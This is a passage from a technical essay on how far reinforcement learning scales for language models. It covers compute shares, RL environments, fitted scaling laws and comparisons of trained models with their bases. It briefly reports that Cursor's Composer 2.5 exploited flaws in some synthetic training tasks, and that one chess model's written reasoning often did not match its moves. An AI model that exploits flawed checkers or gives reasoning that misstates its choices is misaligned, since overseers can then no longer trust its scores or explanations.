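Cursor's 85% is the most specific of these figures, but it includes continued pretraining, which is next-token training on mostly code and so belongs with midtraining. Cursor's public figures don't include the split between continued pretraining and RL, so the table gives the RL share of compute for several possible splits, counting all next-token training as pretraining.

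| Part of Cursor's compute that was RL | RL compute share |
|---|---|
| 100% | 567% |
| 80% | 212% |
| 59% | about 100% |
| 50% | 74% |
| 20% | 20% |

The 85% figure alone doesn't establish that RL used more compute than pretraining, but it probably did, since Cursor calls its RL large-scale and the continued pretraining would otherwise have had to use more than twice the compute of Moonshot's entire contribution.

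An estimate of RL compute should also include generating the rollouts. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active weight, and training on it takes about 6 more. If the model trains on everything it generates, leaving out rollouts understates RL compute by about a quarter. If training discards three rollouts in four, for example because all attempts in a group had the same result, generating them takes more than half of the operations. Agents also need ordinary computers to act on, which a count of GPU FLOP would miss. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, mentions a platform running hundreds of thousands of sandboxed coding environments.

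RL's share of compute can differ severalfold depending on whether it is measured in dollars or in FLOP. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that pretraining achieves 15% to 35% of the operations a chip could theoretically perform. They assume 5% to 20% for RL, because generating rollouts uses chips less efficiently, although their appendix gives 1% to 10%. If we take the geometric midpoint of each range, an RL run that cost as much as pretraining would perform about 44% as many operations, or about 14% with the appendix's figures.

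They also find that final training runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's over slightly later periods. The rest went to things such as experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A company could therefore truthfully claim to spend more on RL than on pretraining even if the final run of its best model used far less compute for RL than for pretraining.

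The ratio of RL compute to pretraining compute can rise without any change in RL if pretraining shrinks. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives an illustrative case in which $2 million of post-training with the new reasoning methods lets a developer cut pretraining from $200 million to $20 million for the same performance. Post-training spending stays at $2 million but rises from 1% to 10% of pretraining spending. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so pretraining compute stayed the same while RL runs grew.

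The reverse may happen at Cursor, which is training a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. If all of Cursor's part in Composer 2.5 was RL, and the new model gets twice as much RL, the ratio of RL to other compute would fall from 567% to about 20%. The absolute amount of RL on a given base is often more informative than this ratio for judging elicitation.

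Distillation makes it unclear how much compute to count as RL. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialist models with fine-tuning and RL, then replacing the mixed RL stage of V3.2 with *on-policy distillation*, in which a model writes its own rollouts and learns to match a teacher's probabilities for each token. Suppose there were ten specialists and the RL for each used 5% as much compute as pretraining. The final model's RL compute would be 50% of pretraining compute if the specialists count and roughly zero if they don't. For the elicitation question they should count, since the behaviours they found through RL end up in the final model.

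Cursor uses both methods in a single run. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company inserts a short hint where a rollout went wrong, such as a list of the available tools after the model calls one that doesn't exist. It then trains the model to give, without the hint, probabilities closer to those it gives with the hint. This provides a signal on particular tokens, so the limit of one bit per rollout doesn't apply to all the compute in Cursor's RL run.

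The speakers also have a commercial interest in their claims. Ba was comparing his company with its rivals at a product launch. Cursor did not mention the Kimi base when it announced Composer 2, an omission Sanger called "a miss", and the 85% figure now appears beside a description of Composer 2.5 as "proprietary intelligence" on an open base. A high number helps Cursor show that it is selling more than Moonshot's model. This helps explain why Cursor combined continued pretraining and RL in one figure, but it is no reason to think the figure is false.

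### Why growth slows near parity

Epoch AI argued in May 2025 that RL compute couldn't keep growing tenfold every few months, as it had between o1 and o3. Within about a year it would reach the scale of the largest training runs, and then it could grow only as fast as they did, about fourfold a year. RL compute would have to grow about 170-fold to get from Erdil's estimate for R1 to $10^{26}$ FLOP, which would take seven to eleven months at a tenfold increase every three to five months. Starting from the lower figure for R1-Zero adds two to four months, so the projection hardly depends on the accuracy of the R1 estimate.

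The reason for the slowdown is simple arithmetic. If pretraining costs 1 unit and the RL compute share is $s$, the total is $1+s$.

| RL compute share | Total compute | Increase from the row above | Most that RL could still grow within this total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | – | 101 times |
| 10% | 1.10 | 9% | 11 times |
| 100% | 2.00 | 82% | 2 times |
| 1,000% | 11.00 | 450% (5.5 times the total) | 1.1 times |

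The first tenfold increase in RL compute barely raises total training compute, the second nearly doubles it, and the third multiplies it by 5.5. The last column shows how much RL compute could grow if a developer moved the whole budget to RL and left nothing for pretraining. If RL and pretraining already used equal compute, this would only double RL compute.

Developers have some ways around this. They can move compute from experiments to final runs, or start from a base model that another company paid to train, as Cursor did. They can also use a smaller base, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, which Epoch AI says probably took less total compute than GPT-4.5. But each option has a limit, and a developer that has used them all up has to pay about ten times as much for each further tenfold increase in RL compute. In September 2025, Epoch AI did not expect the fast growth to last much more than another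 year.

The largest developers are hard to place on this table. Epoch AI has given a range of 10% to 200% of pretraining compute for GPT-5, which would make RL anything from a minor addition to the larger part of training. In the July 2026 debate over Byrnes's argument, participants suggested figures from 20% to over 50% of compute. If those are fractions of total compute, they would correspond to 25% and over 100% of pretraining compute. They were guesses in an argument about something else and deserve very little weight. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) still described the data on RL scaling as thin.

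### The supply of environments

Compute is useful for RL only if there are suitable tasks to train on. An RL *environment* is a task together with its tools, files and checker. It might be a code repository with a failing test, or a copy of a travel website where the model has to find the cheapest listing.

For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment companies and AI developers. Most put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, though complex software tasks can cost $20,000. A replica of a website costs around $20,000, and a good replica of a product like Slack can cost $300,000, but one replica may support hundreds of tasks. Exclusive use costs four to five times more.

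They compare these prices with the amount developers spend on compute for each task during RL, which Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates at about $2,400. Mechanize benefits from a high estimate because it sells tasks, and high compute spending makes expensive tasks look like good value. At that rate, an RL run with $100 million of compute would use about 42,000 tasks, and those tasks would cost between $8 million and $83 million.

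The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. At ordinary prices, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks, enough to use $1.2 billion to $12 billion of compute. For comparison, Barber and Denain cite a projection of $19 billion for OpenAI's research compute in 2026. At least the largest companies therefore seem to have enough money for tasks.

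Interviewees said the main bottleneck was maintaining quality while scaling up. One said that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work, and another complained of buggy website copies that were useless for training. The most important requirement was a checker that the model can't exploit, which usually takes many rounds of revision.

Tasks also become less useful for training as the model learns to solve them. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once the model passes about 70% of the time. A larger run therefore can't simply repeat the same tasks. The Composer 2 run never used the same prompt twice. During the Composer 2.5 run, Cursor selected and created harder problems as the model began to solve most of the existing ones.

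Developers increasingly use software to build the tasks. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one type, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model has to write it again so that the original tests pass. Cursor also uses earlier versions of Composer to set up and verify new environments. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) describes a similar pipeline that generates tasks with reference solutions and filters them by quality and difficulty. DeepSeek used standard training algorithms and credits essentially all of its post-training gains to data and environments that are more plentiful, more varied and easier to check.

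If DeepSeek is right, a model could learn very different amounts from the same RL compute, depending on the tasks it trains on. Automation should make tasks much cheaper to create, so the number of tasks may not limit RL for long, but flaws in them still could. Cursor found that Composer 2.5 exploited flaws in some of its synthetic tasks.

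## Reading the curves of performance against compute

Once RL uses about as much compute as pretraining, each further increase becomes expensive, so it matters how much the extra compute improves the model. Researchers estimate this by plotting the model's score against RL compute and fitting a curve. Some fit an S-shaped curve, which levels off at a ceiling, while others fit a straight line against the logarithm of compute, which never levels off.

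### The sigmoid law

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, proposed an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, for the average score $R$ after an amount $C$ of RL compute:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

- $R_0$ is the score before RL.
- $A$ is the ceiling, the score the model would approach with unlimited RL compute.
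- $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain.
- $B$ sets how steeply the score rises around that point.

Rearranging the formula gives $g/(1-g) = (C/C_{\text{mid}})^B$, where $g$ is the fraction of the possible gain made so far. Ten times the compute multiplies $g/(1-g)$ by 10 if $B=1$ and by 100 if $B=2$.

Suppose a model starts at 0.2 and has a ceiling of 0.6, with $B=1$ and $C_{\text{mid}}$ at 10,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). It scores 0.400 after 10,000 hours, 0.564 after 100,000 and 0.596 after 1,000,000, so the last 900,000 hours add about 0.03. With $B=2$, the model would reach 0.596 after 100,000 hours.

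Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning on written-out reasoning. They trained it on about 52,000 mathematics problems and held out another 1,000 from the same collection. Every 100 updates, the model made 16 attempts at each held-out problem, and the average pass rate gave one point on the curve. They usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit, because the score climbs quickly then and doesn't follow the sigmoid. Early comparisons of training methods took about 4,000 GPU-hours each. They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and ran it for up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

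For that longest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours and predicted a ceiling of 0.645. The score stayed close to the prediction over the next 50,000 hours, but their fitted values ($B=1.70$, $C_{\text{mid}}=10{,}909$) imply that the model had already made 93% of its possible gain by the halfway point and 98% by the end. The test therefore covered a short and fairly flat part of the curve.

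The ceiling also depends on which curve one fits. Pretraining researchers usually use a power law, $A - D/C^B$, where $D$ is a constant. Fitted to the same first half of the run, the power law gave a ceiling of 1.0, which fell to 0.74 when the first 5,000 hours were left out. The sigmoid gave 0.645 with or without those hours, which is a good reason to prefer it for this run but a weaker reason to trust a ceiling inferred from a run that has not yet begun to flatten.

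### What raises the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues found that several changes to the training method moved the performance ceiling. If the base model fixed that ceiling, such changes should alter only how quickly the score reaches it. Across three repeats of one run, the fitted ceiling varied by up to 0.015, so they treat differences below 0.02 as noise.

| Change | Ceiling before | Ceiling after |
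|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, in an early recipe | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Larger batches (768 to 2,048) | 0.610 | 0.645 |
| Longer rollouts (14,000 to 32,000 tokens) | 0.610 | 0.645 |
| Larger model (Llama-4 Scout instead of the 8-billion model) | 0.610 | 0.710 |

The plateau at 0.52 in the first row comes from a rounding problem. The software that generates rollouts and the software that computes updates gave slightly different probabilities for the same token, and RL is very sensitive to such mismatches. Someone who saw only the curve might have mistaken the plateau for a limit of the base model.

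The choice of loss function, which turns rewards into weight changes, also moved the ceiling. So did the limit that one common loss function places on how far a single update can usefully raise a token's probability. Other choices, such as how to average the loss over tokens and how to normalise the advantages, mostly changed the speed. The paper lists the selection of training problems among the choices that mainly affect speed, but dropping problems the model already solved 90% of the time raised the fitted ceiling in an early test.

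"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" combines the good design choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reverses them one at a time, including the precision fix. Every variant levelled off within about 0.02 of the others, though most got there more slowly. Scout, a larger model, beat the 8-billion-parameter model's best score with a sixth of the RL compute. Both results are consistent with the base model setting the ceiling. But each variant differed from ScaleRL in only one component, so they were hardly independent recipes. Longer rollouts also raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score above 0.61, which suggests that part of the plateau came from limiting how long the model could reason.

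The training tasks could also cause a plateau, and these experiments provide little evidence about that. More compute meant more passes over the same 52,000 problems, at about 1,500 GPU-hours per pass, so a run of 16,000 GPU-hours made roughly ten passes. A model that has learned what it can from those problems will stop improving even if it could learn more from others. To check, researchers could keep the base model and the recipe fixed, add new training problems, and see whether the score on the original held-out problems starts rising again. For the same reason, a ceiling fitted to these runs doesn't carry over to a developer like Cursor, which adds harder problems as its runs proceed.

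Improvement on held-out problems similar to the training problems does not guarantee improvement on other tasks. When training used small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early while the held-out score kept rising.

An average pass rate also doesn't show how many problems the model can solve. The same sigmoid, with a ceiling of 0.6, could describe a model that always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest, or one that solves every problem 60% of the time. Pass@16 would be 60% for the first model and almost 100% for the second.

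### The log-linear law

Most runs stop long before a plateau, so several groups have fitted a simpler law:

$$R(C) = R_{\text{ref}} + b\,\log_{10}(C/C_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $R_{\text{ref}}$ is the score at a reference amount of compute $C_{\text{ref}}$, and each tenfold increase in compute adds $b$ to the score. Over a short range this line is nearly the same as the sigmoid, because any smooth curve looks straight close up. The tangent to the earlier example's curve at its midpoint has $b = 0.23$.

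| GPU-hours | Sigmoid | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 20,000 | 0.467 | 0.469 |
| 100,000 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.60 | 0.86 |

When compute doubles from the midpoint, the two laws differ by less than 0.003, which is too little for an ordinary evaluation to detect. When it increases a hundredfold, they differ by 0.26. The straight line passes a score of 1, or 100%, at about four million hours, so it must eventually fail on any test scored as a percentage.

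Cheng and colleagues compared the two laws in October 2026, using the Qwen3-14B-Base runs that provided their evidence on solution strategies. They fitted both laws to the first 200 updates, then continued training to update 350, by which point the runs had used nearly twice the GPU-hours. Both laws fitted the first 200 updates almost perfectly. For the later updates, they reliably predicted mathematics benchmark scores and average scores, but were much less reliable for coding and planning. This is a harder test than predicting scores on held-out problems of the training type, but it covers only about a factor of two in compute. The compute gap between R1-Zero and the largest recent RL runs is probably closer to a factor of a hundred.

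Which law predicted better depended on the training problems. The model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line. A second model, trained from the same base with 5,000 coding problems added, flattened out, and the straight line overestimated its scores. This may be because it was further along its curve, as it scored 46% on AIME 2024 after 200 updates, against 33% for the first model. The flattening therefore need not mean that the coding problems used up the model's potential.

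Cheng and colleagues also prove that both laws approximate the score over a limited range of compute in their simplified model, where RL changes how often a system picks each of its existing strategies.

RL can produce the same performance curve whether it elicits a method the model already knows or teaches it a new one. Suppose a model knows two methods for a kind of problem, one that works 20% of the time and one that works 60% of the time, and at first it nearly always uses the worse one. If the odds of choosing the better method grow in proportion to RL compute, the score follows exactly the sigmoid in the table, from 0.2 up to 0.6, even though the model has learned no new method. A model that invented the better method during training and gradually used it more could produce the same curve. A plateau doesn't distinguish the two cases either, since a newly learned method can also stop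 improving.

### Ord's estimate from OpenAI's charts

These experiments used open models and modest budgets. Public evidence from the largest developers has mainly been a few charts from OpenAI. Ord used those charts in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) to estimate that RL compute must grow 10,000 times to give the same improvement as 100 times more *inference* compute, which is the compute the finished model uses to think about each question.

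OpenAI's announcement of o1 had two charts of AIME accuracy, one against RL compute and one against inference compute. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but both axes were logarithmic and covered about a 100-fold increase. That increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. The RL line was therefore about half as steep, and Ord concluded that going from 20% to 80% would take a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute, compared with 100-fold for inference.

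Ord then checked this against a later chart for o3, where four tenfold increases in RL compute raised accuracy on another version of AIME from about 26% to 88%. He also compared models at different thinking lengths. o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, which had ten times more RL compute, and this fits the estimate. o3 also needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5, but this is a weak test because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5's RL compute and Ord assumed another tenfold increase.

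The figure of 10,000 is rough. The readings from the o1 chart give about 4,300, and those from the o3 chart give about 7,400. Small errors in reading the slope also change the result a lot. A slope of 20 points per tenfold increase in compute, rather than the 15 or 16 on these charts, would give 1,000.

Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute, which earlier estimates equate with about 1,000 times more inference compute. Ord assumes that RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, so matching one such step would take 1,000,000 times more RL compute. He thinks developers had already made an increase of that size by October 2025, using little compute because they started from almost nothing. By his calculation, another millionfold increase from the scale of Grok 4 would take five new data centres for every GPU xAI had used, and five years of the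 world's electricity. The millionfold estimate multiplies several rough conversion rates, so it deserves much less confidence than the first estimate.

In a February 2026 reply to Ord, Epoch AI agreed that extra inference often looks cheaper than extra RL for tasks a model can already solve by thinking longer. It objected that Ord had read slopes from a few points on unnumbered axes, and that a better training method could change the slope. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL's curve rose more than twice as steeply as that of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1. If OpenAI's slope doubled, the factor of 10,000 would fall to 100. Epoch AI noted that those experiments were far smaller than o1's training, and that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while RL was a small part of the total cost.

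Ord links the poor returns to the small amount of information in each rollout. But if RL were less efficient than pretraining by a constant factor, its curve would move to the right without becoming flatter. A flatter curve requires the efficiency to *fall* during training, as Ord accepted when readers raised the point. This could happen if rollouts get longer during training. If their length grows in proportion to the number of updates, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute gives only ten times as many updates. That alone would halve the slope. If so, the flat curve partly reflects the compute needed to teach a model to think for longer, and it doesn't show that the base model is running out of abilities to elicit.

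Ord's exchange rate between RL and thinking relies on an inference chart that measures o1 after RL, so it doesn't show that a base model could make up for missing RL by thinking longer. If it could, RL would mostly save the user some attempts, which would support the elicitation view. But Ord attributes most of the gain from the first reasoning models to RL, which unlocked the ability to make good use of reasoning about 30 times longer. Giving the base model 100 times more tokens might achieve very little. Epoch AI goes further and says that more RL lets models do tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of inference, including many of the long software tasks used by the evaluation group METR. That would refute the support version of the elicitation view, but Epoch AI gives no measurements for the claim.

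### Chess from pretraining to RL

Frontier developers release neither their base models nor their training curves, so it is hard to study how pretraining affects what RL can add. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, controlled both stages by training small language models on chess. Their July 2026 study has three stages:

1. Pretraining on human games from the website Lichess. The models had between 5 million and 1 billion parameters and learned to predict the next move in a vocabulary of only 81 tokens.
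2. Supervised fine-tuning on 33,000 puzzles with artificial reasoning. Another pretrained model proposed possible continuations, and the model learned to write these out before choosing one.
3. RL on about 62,000 puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if the model found every correct move in the solution.

They ran RL on 36 combinations of model size and pretraining length, using models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. Because most runs never reached a plateau, they fitted the log-linear law to each one and then looked for properties of the pretrained model that predicted the result. The combined law is

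$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\log_{10}(C/C_{\text{ref}})$$

where $L$ is the pretraining loss (how badly the model predicts moves in unseen human games), $N$ is its number of parameters and $T$ is the number of tokens in pretraining. The first term is the score at a fixed amount of RL, and it rises as the loss falls. The second term is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL. It depends mainly on $T$, so models that had seen more games also learned faster from RL.

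The link between pretraining loss and the score after RL was very strong and grew stronger with more RL, with the rank correlation rising from 0.93 at $10^{16}$ FLOP of RL to 0.99 at $10^{20}$. We would expect the link to weaken if RL were steadily replacing what the models had learned from human games with new discoveries. Its strengthening is therefore decent evidence that the base model continues to matter, at least over this range. But this doesn't settle whether the base model already had the behaviours seen after RL, since a better start could also help a model discover new ones.

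They also fitted sigmoids for the 20-million-parameter model, the only size whose runs came near a plateau. The fitted ceilings ranged from 0.12 to 0.47 and were higher for models with lower pretraining loss. This is cleaner evidence that the base model can determine the height of a plateau than the comparison with Scout, because the recipe, tasks and model size were the same throughout.

The law also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between pretraining and RL. When the total is small, nearly all of it should go to pretraining, because RL achieves little when it starts from a weak model. RL's share should grow with the total, from about 20% where the best model size is 50 million parameters to about 28% where it is 680 million. If fine-tuning is left out, RL compute is then 25% and 39% of pretraining compute, so RL still gets much less than pretraining. Performance is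 fairly flat around the best split, so a developer could miss it by some distance and lose little.

It would be unwise to apply these percentages to frontier models, because the law only covers totals up to $10^{21}$ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the compute used in the largest training runs. When Shen and colleagues predicted the 680-million-parameter model's results from the smaller models alone, the typical error was 0.048, about two and a half times their usual error. However, in a check on mathematics, they pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on 10 to 200 billion tokens and again found that longer pretraining gave both a higher score after RL and faster improvement during it.

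In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to play chess and likewise found that measurements before RL predicted its playing strength afterwards. But playing strength alone didn't show whether the model's written reasoning matched its moves. Fine-tuning the model to name the best move directly led to the strongest play after RL, but its reasoning often didn't match the move it chose. Fine-tuning on sequences of several moves led to similar strength, with reasoning that did match.

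### Correct moves that were rare before RL

Chess also lets researchers examine more than the score, because each position has a short list of legal moves and the model assigns a probability to each. Shen and colleagues sampled 128 pieces of reasoning per puzzle from a 50-million-parameter model, before RL and at several points up to update 750, and averaged each move's probability over the samples.

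On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often strengthened correct moves that had been "nearly absent", meaning they had a probability below 5% and ranked outside the top three. In one of the hardest puzzles, the correct move went from a low probability to being the model's first choice.

The 5% threshold is too generous to show that these moves were new behaviour. A move with a probability of 4% would turn up in about half of all sets of 16 attempts and in nearly every set of 128, so it is well within the model's support. The category may also include moves with a probability of one in a million, which would be far more interesting to find, but the threshold doesn't separate them from the 4% moves. A move also counted as found once it entered the top three, even if the model still usually played something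 else.

The comparison also starts after supervised fine-tuning. In that hardest puzzle, the pretrained model put about 95% of its probability on one wrong move. Fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves, and RL then concentrated it on the right one. If one compares the final model with the pretrained one, part of RL's apparent effect is therefore due to fine-tuning.

Whole solutions are much harder to find than single moves. If a puzzle needs three correct moves and the model has a 4% chance of finding each, it finds all three about once in 16,000 attempts, too rarely for RL to find the solution by practising on that puzzle. Most of the training puzzles came from the two easiest of five difficulty levels, so the model probably learned to find such moves on easier puzzles and applied the skill to harder ones. This would be a natural example of the gradual route to new behaviour,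 though the study doesn't trace individual skills from easy puzzles to hard ones.

Shen and colleagues also tested whether RL was simply sharpening, meaning that it raised every move's probability to the same power. The best-fitting power accounted for only 17% of the overall change by update 750, and RL changed the probabilities in different ways on different puzzles. This rules out uniform sharpening, but making only some existing moves more likely is still elicitation.

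RL made the model worse at some hard puzzles. When the correct move stayed outside the model's top three, training often made the model more likely to play the wrong move it already preferred. The model also searched more broadly but not more deeply, and it still struggled with lines longer than five moves. For all but the smallest model, pass@1 kept rising while pass@16 stayed nearly flat or fell slightly, and more pretraining was often the better way to raise pass@16. Because pass@16 is an average, it can stay flat even when the model learns to solve some puzzles and loses the ability to solve a similar number of others.

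## Comparing a trained model with its base

Because averages have this weakness, a good test of the elicitation view compares the trained model with its base problem by problem, identifying those that only the trained model solves and those that it can no longer solve. Anyone can do this with open models when developers release both versions, as they often do. Published comparisons still reach opposite conclusions, partly because small choices of method can create or remove most of the gap between the two models.

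### How to make the comparison fair

1. Use the checkpoint on which RL actually started. Many open RL models start from a *distilled* model, meaning one fine-tuned on reasoning that a stronger model wrote. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that one of these, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had a clearly higher pass@k than Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model it came from. Comparing an RL model built on the distilled version with plain Qwen would credit RL with the effect of distillation.

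2. Draw the same number of samples from both models, with the same randomness setting and a prompt that both can follow. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, report a base model that scored 39.6% on GSM8K from the bare question and 74.8% when the prompt included a few worked examples. After RL it scored 76.0% without examples. On the harder MATH-500, examples recovered only about a third of RL's gain.

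3. Give both models enough tokens to finish. An attempt that hits the limit before reaching an answer counts as wrong, so a model that has learned to be brief can look like one that reasons better.

4. Grade the answer and ignore its packaging. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) regraded 500 multiple-choice items for Qwen2.5-7B and an RL model trained from it. The usual grader read only answers inside a LaTeX box, which the RL model had learned to use and the base mostly hadn't. RL's gain was 30.6 points with that grader, but 9.8 points with one that also read the text.

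5. Draw fresh samples on every problem that only one model solved, in both directions, since some of these wins will be luck.

6. Read the solutions that decide the result. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Passing a full set of unit tests by luck is much less likely.

7. Remove problems that either model may have seen. A problem from the RL training set can make RL look creative, and one from the pretraining data can make the base look capable when it is only remembering. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) dropped every problem whose text matched one in six RL training sets, which left 1,264. It then analysed separately 268 problems from competitions in 2025 and 2026, newer than the training data of one group of models. Dates are the safer control, because text matching misses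 reworded copies.

### Bases that overtook their RL models

Yue and colleagues started the modern dispute in April 2025. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 base models with versions trained by RL without prior supervised fine-tuning, drawing up to 1,024 samples per problem. They also tested programming and visual reasoning, where the RL models had started from instruction-tuned or distilled models. None of the prompts included worked examples, which if anything put the base models at a disadvantage.

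The RL models solved more problems than their bases when each model had one attempt per problem. The bases caught up somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts, then overtook the RL models. On Minerva, a science and mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems, and its RL version solved 19, all of which the base also solved. On one consecutive set of problems from a programming benchmark, the base solved 23 and the RL model solved 20, including one that the base missed.

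Yue and colleagues also ran RL themselves on Qwen2.5-7B, with 2,000 competition problems for training and 821 similar ones held out.

| Updates | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, held-out | pass@256, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

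The drop in pass@256 on the held-out set is about 43 problems, and most of it came after update 150. After that point, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the held-out ones. With 128 questions per update, the run went through its 2,000 training problems about 29 times. The narrowing therefore coincided with what looks like ordinary overfitting, and a larger, more varied set of problems might have avoided some of it. Early on, coverage was nearly flat, which is still sharpening but a milder result than a model losing abilities as it trains.

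Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' lead. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. They found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the RL model's 25. For AIME, they first removed problems that the base model could occasionally answer without reasoning, which left 18 of the 30. Among the hardest of those, the base model had valid reasoning on five of six clear cases and the RL model on four of six. These samples are small, but the programming results showed the same pattern, and guessing hardly helps in programming.

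The claim that *all* of the RL model's reasoning already exists in the base model has weaker support. It relies partly on perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens. The RL model's answers had low perplexity under the base model, but the test used only two AIME problems.

The main objection is that the runs were short. Each had 450 updates of 1,024 rollouts, or about 461,000 rollouts in total, less than a tenth of the number used to train R1-Zero. Yue and colleagues left open whether scaling up RL would eventually make the trained model outperform its base. They suggested that better exploration, or tasks where the model acts over many turns and sees the results, might make this possible.

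Some practitioners have drawn a stronger conclusion. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a check on 30 problems in which the base model solved 20 within 64 attempts. The RL model solved 19, none of them among the ten that the base had failed. The team then cancelled a planned longer run, reasoning that more RL would only sharpen the model further. But zero successes in ten is compatible with RL making as many as a quarter of such problems solvable. A short run also can't show that a longer one would have the same effect, and the next experiment casts doubt on that inference.

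### Training for longer

In ProRL (May 2025), Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters for 2,000 updates. A second version continued to 3,000, on 136,000 problems from mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They reported that training this long expanded the set of problems the model could solve. They argued that base models catch up with trained ones mainly in areas where the base has already had a lot of training.

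Running RL for thousands of updates takes some care. In a prolonged run described in *Scaling Up RL* (2025), the programming score fell sharply when the team continued training without changes. To continue, they had to replace the reference copy of the model and clear the optimiser's running averages. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) notes that many earlier studies stopped after a few hundred updates, and proposes that RL first narrows the range of problems a model can solve and later widens it. If that were right, Yue and colleagues and ProRL would have studied different stages of the same process.

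Wu and colleagues compared both versions of ProRL with the distilled base model on 3,404 questions, drawing 1,024 to 16,384 samples per question.

| | Both solved | Only the RL model | Only the base | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v1 (2,000 updates) | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL v2 (3,000 updates) | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |

After a thousand more updates, the number of questions that only the RL model solved had risen by twelve, as had the number that only the base solved, so the net loss was still 127. The proposed order of narrowing and widening didn't hold up well either. On two benchmarks, Wu and colleagues saw coverage rise partway through training, then end below its starting level.

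The results support a weaker version of ProRL's claim. Of the 48 questions that only v2 solved, 39 were outside mathematics. On three families of puzzles, v1 kept its lead over the base at the largest number of samples tried. One was BoxNet, the planning task on which Cheng and colleagues also saw pass@1024 rise. These results fit the argument that RL adds most where the base has had little training. But the lead doesn't persist on every unfamiliar puzzle. On a hard graph-colouring task, RL raised single-attempt success from 12% to 96%, but both models solved every question within 2,048 attempts.

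The base's 175 wins are also open to doubt, because some could be lucky guesses. On AIME 2024, the base solved 93.3% of problems within 8,192 attempts and ProRL v1 solved 83.3%, a difference of three problems. A model that guessed at random in a tenth of its attempts would have a 56% chance of hitting a given AIME answer at least once in that many attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, where the answer is also a single number, the base scored 4% with one attempt and the trained model scored 28%. With 1,024 attempts, the base scored 40% and the trained model 30%. Some of the base's lead there could be luck as well. The imbalance of 175 to 48 is too large to be chance variation between two equally capable models, but it could arise because the base guesses more widely.

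Training a given base model on given problems also doesn't always narrow its coverage. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same set of mathematics problems, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with RL. Supervised fine-tuning maintained or widened coverage on all six benchmarks, while RL reduced it on four.

### Finishing, reliability and reach

The most careful comparison so far is Yang's *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), which covers 20 released RL models. Yang sampled each model and its base eight times per problem at several token limits, then split every change in pass@1 into three parts.

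- *Finishing* is the part that comes from reaching an answer before the tokens run out.
- *Reliability* is the part that comes from being right more often once finished.
- *Reach* is the part that comes from problems the other model couldn't solve.

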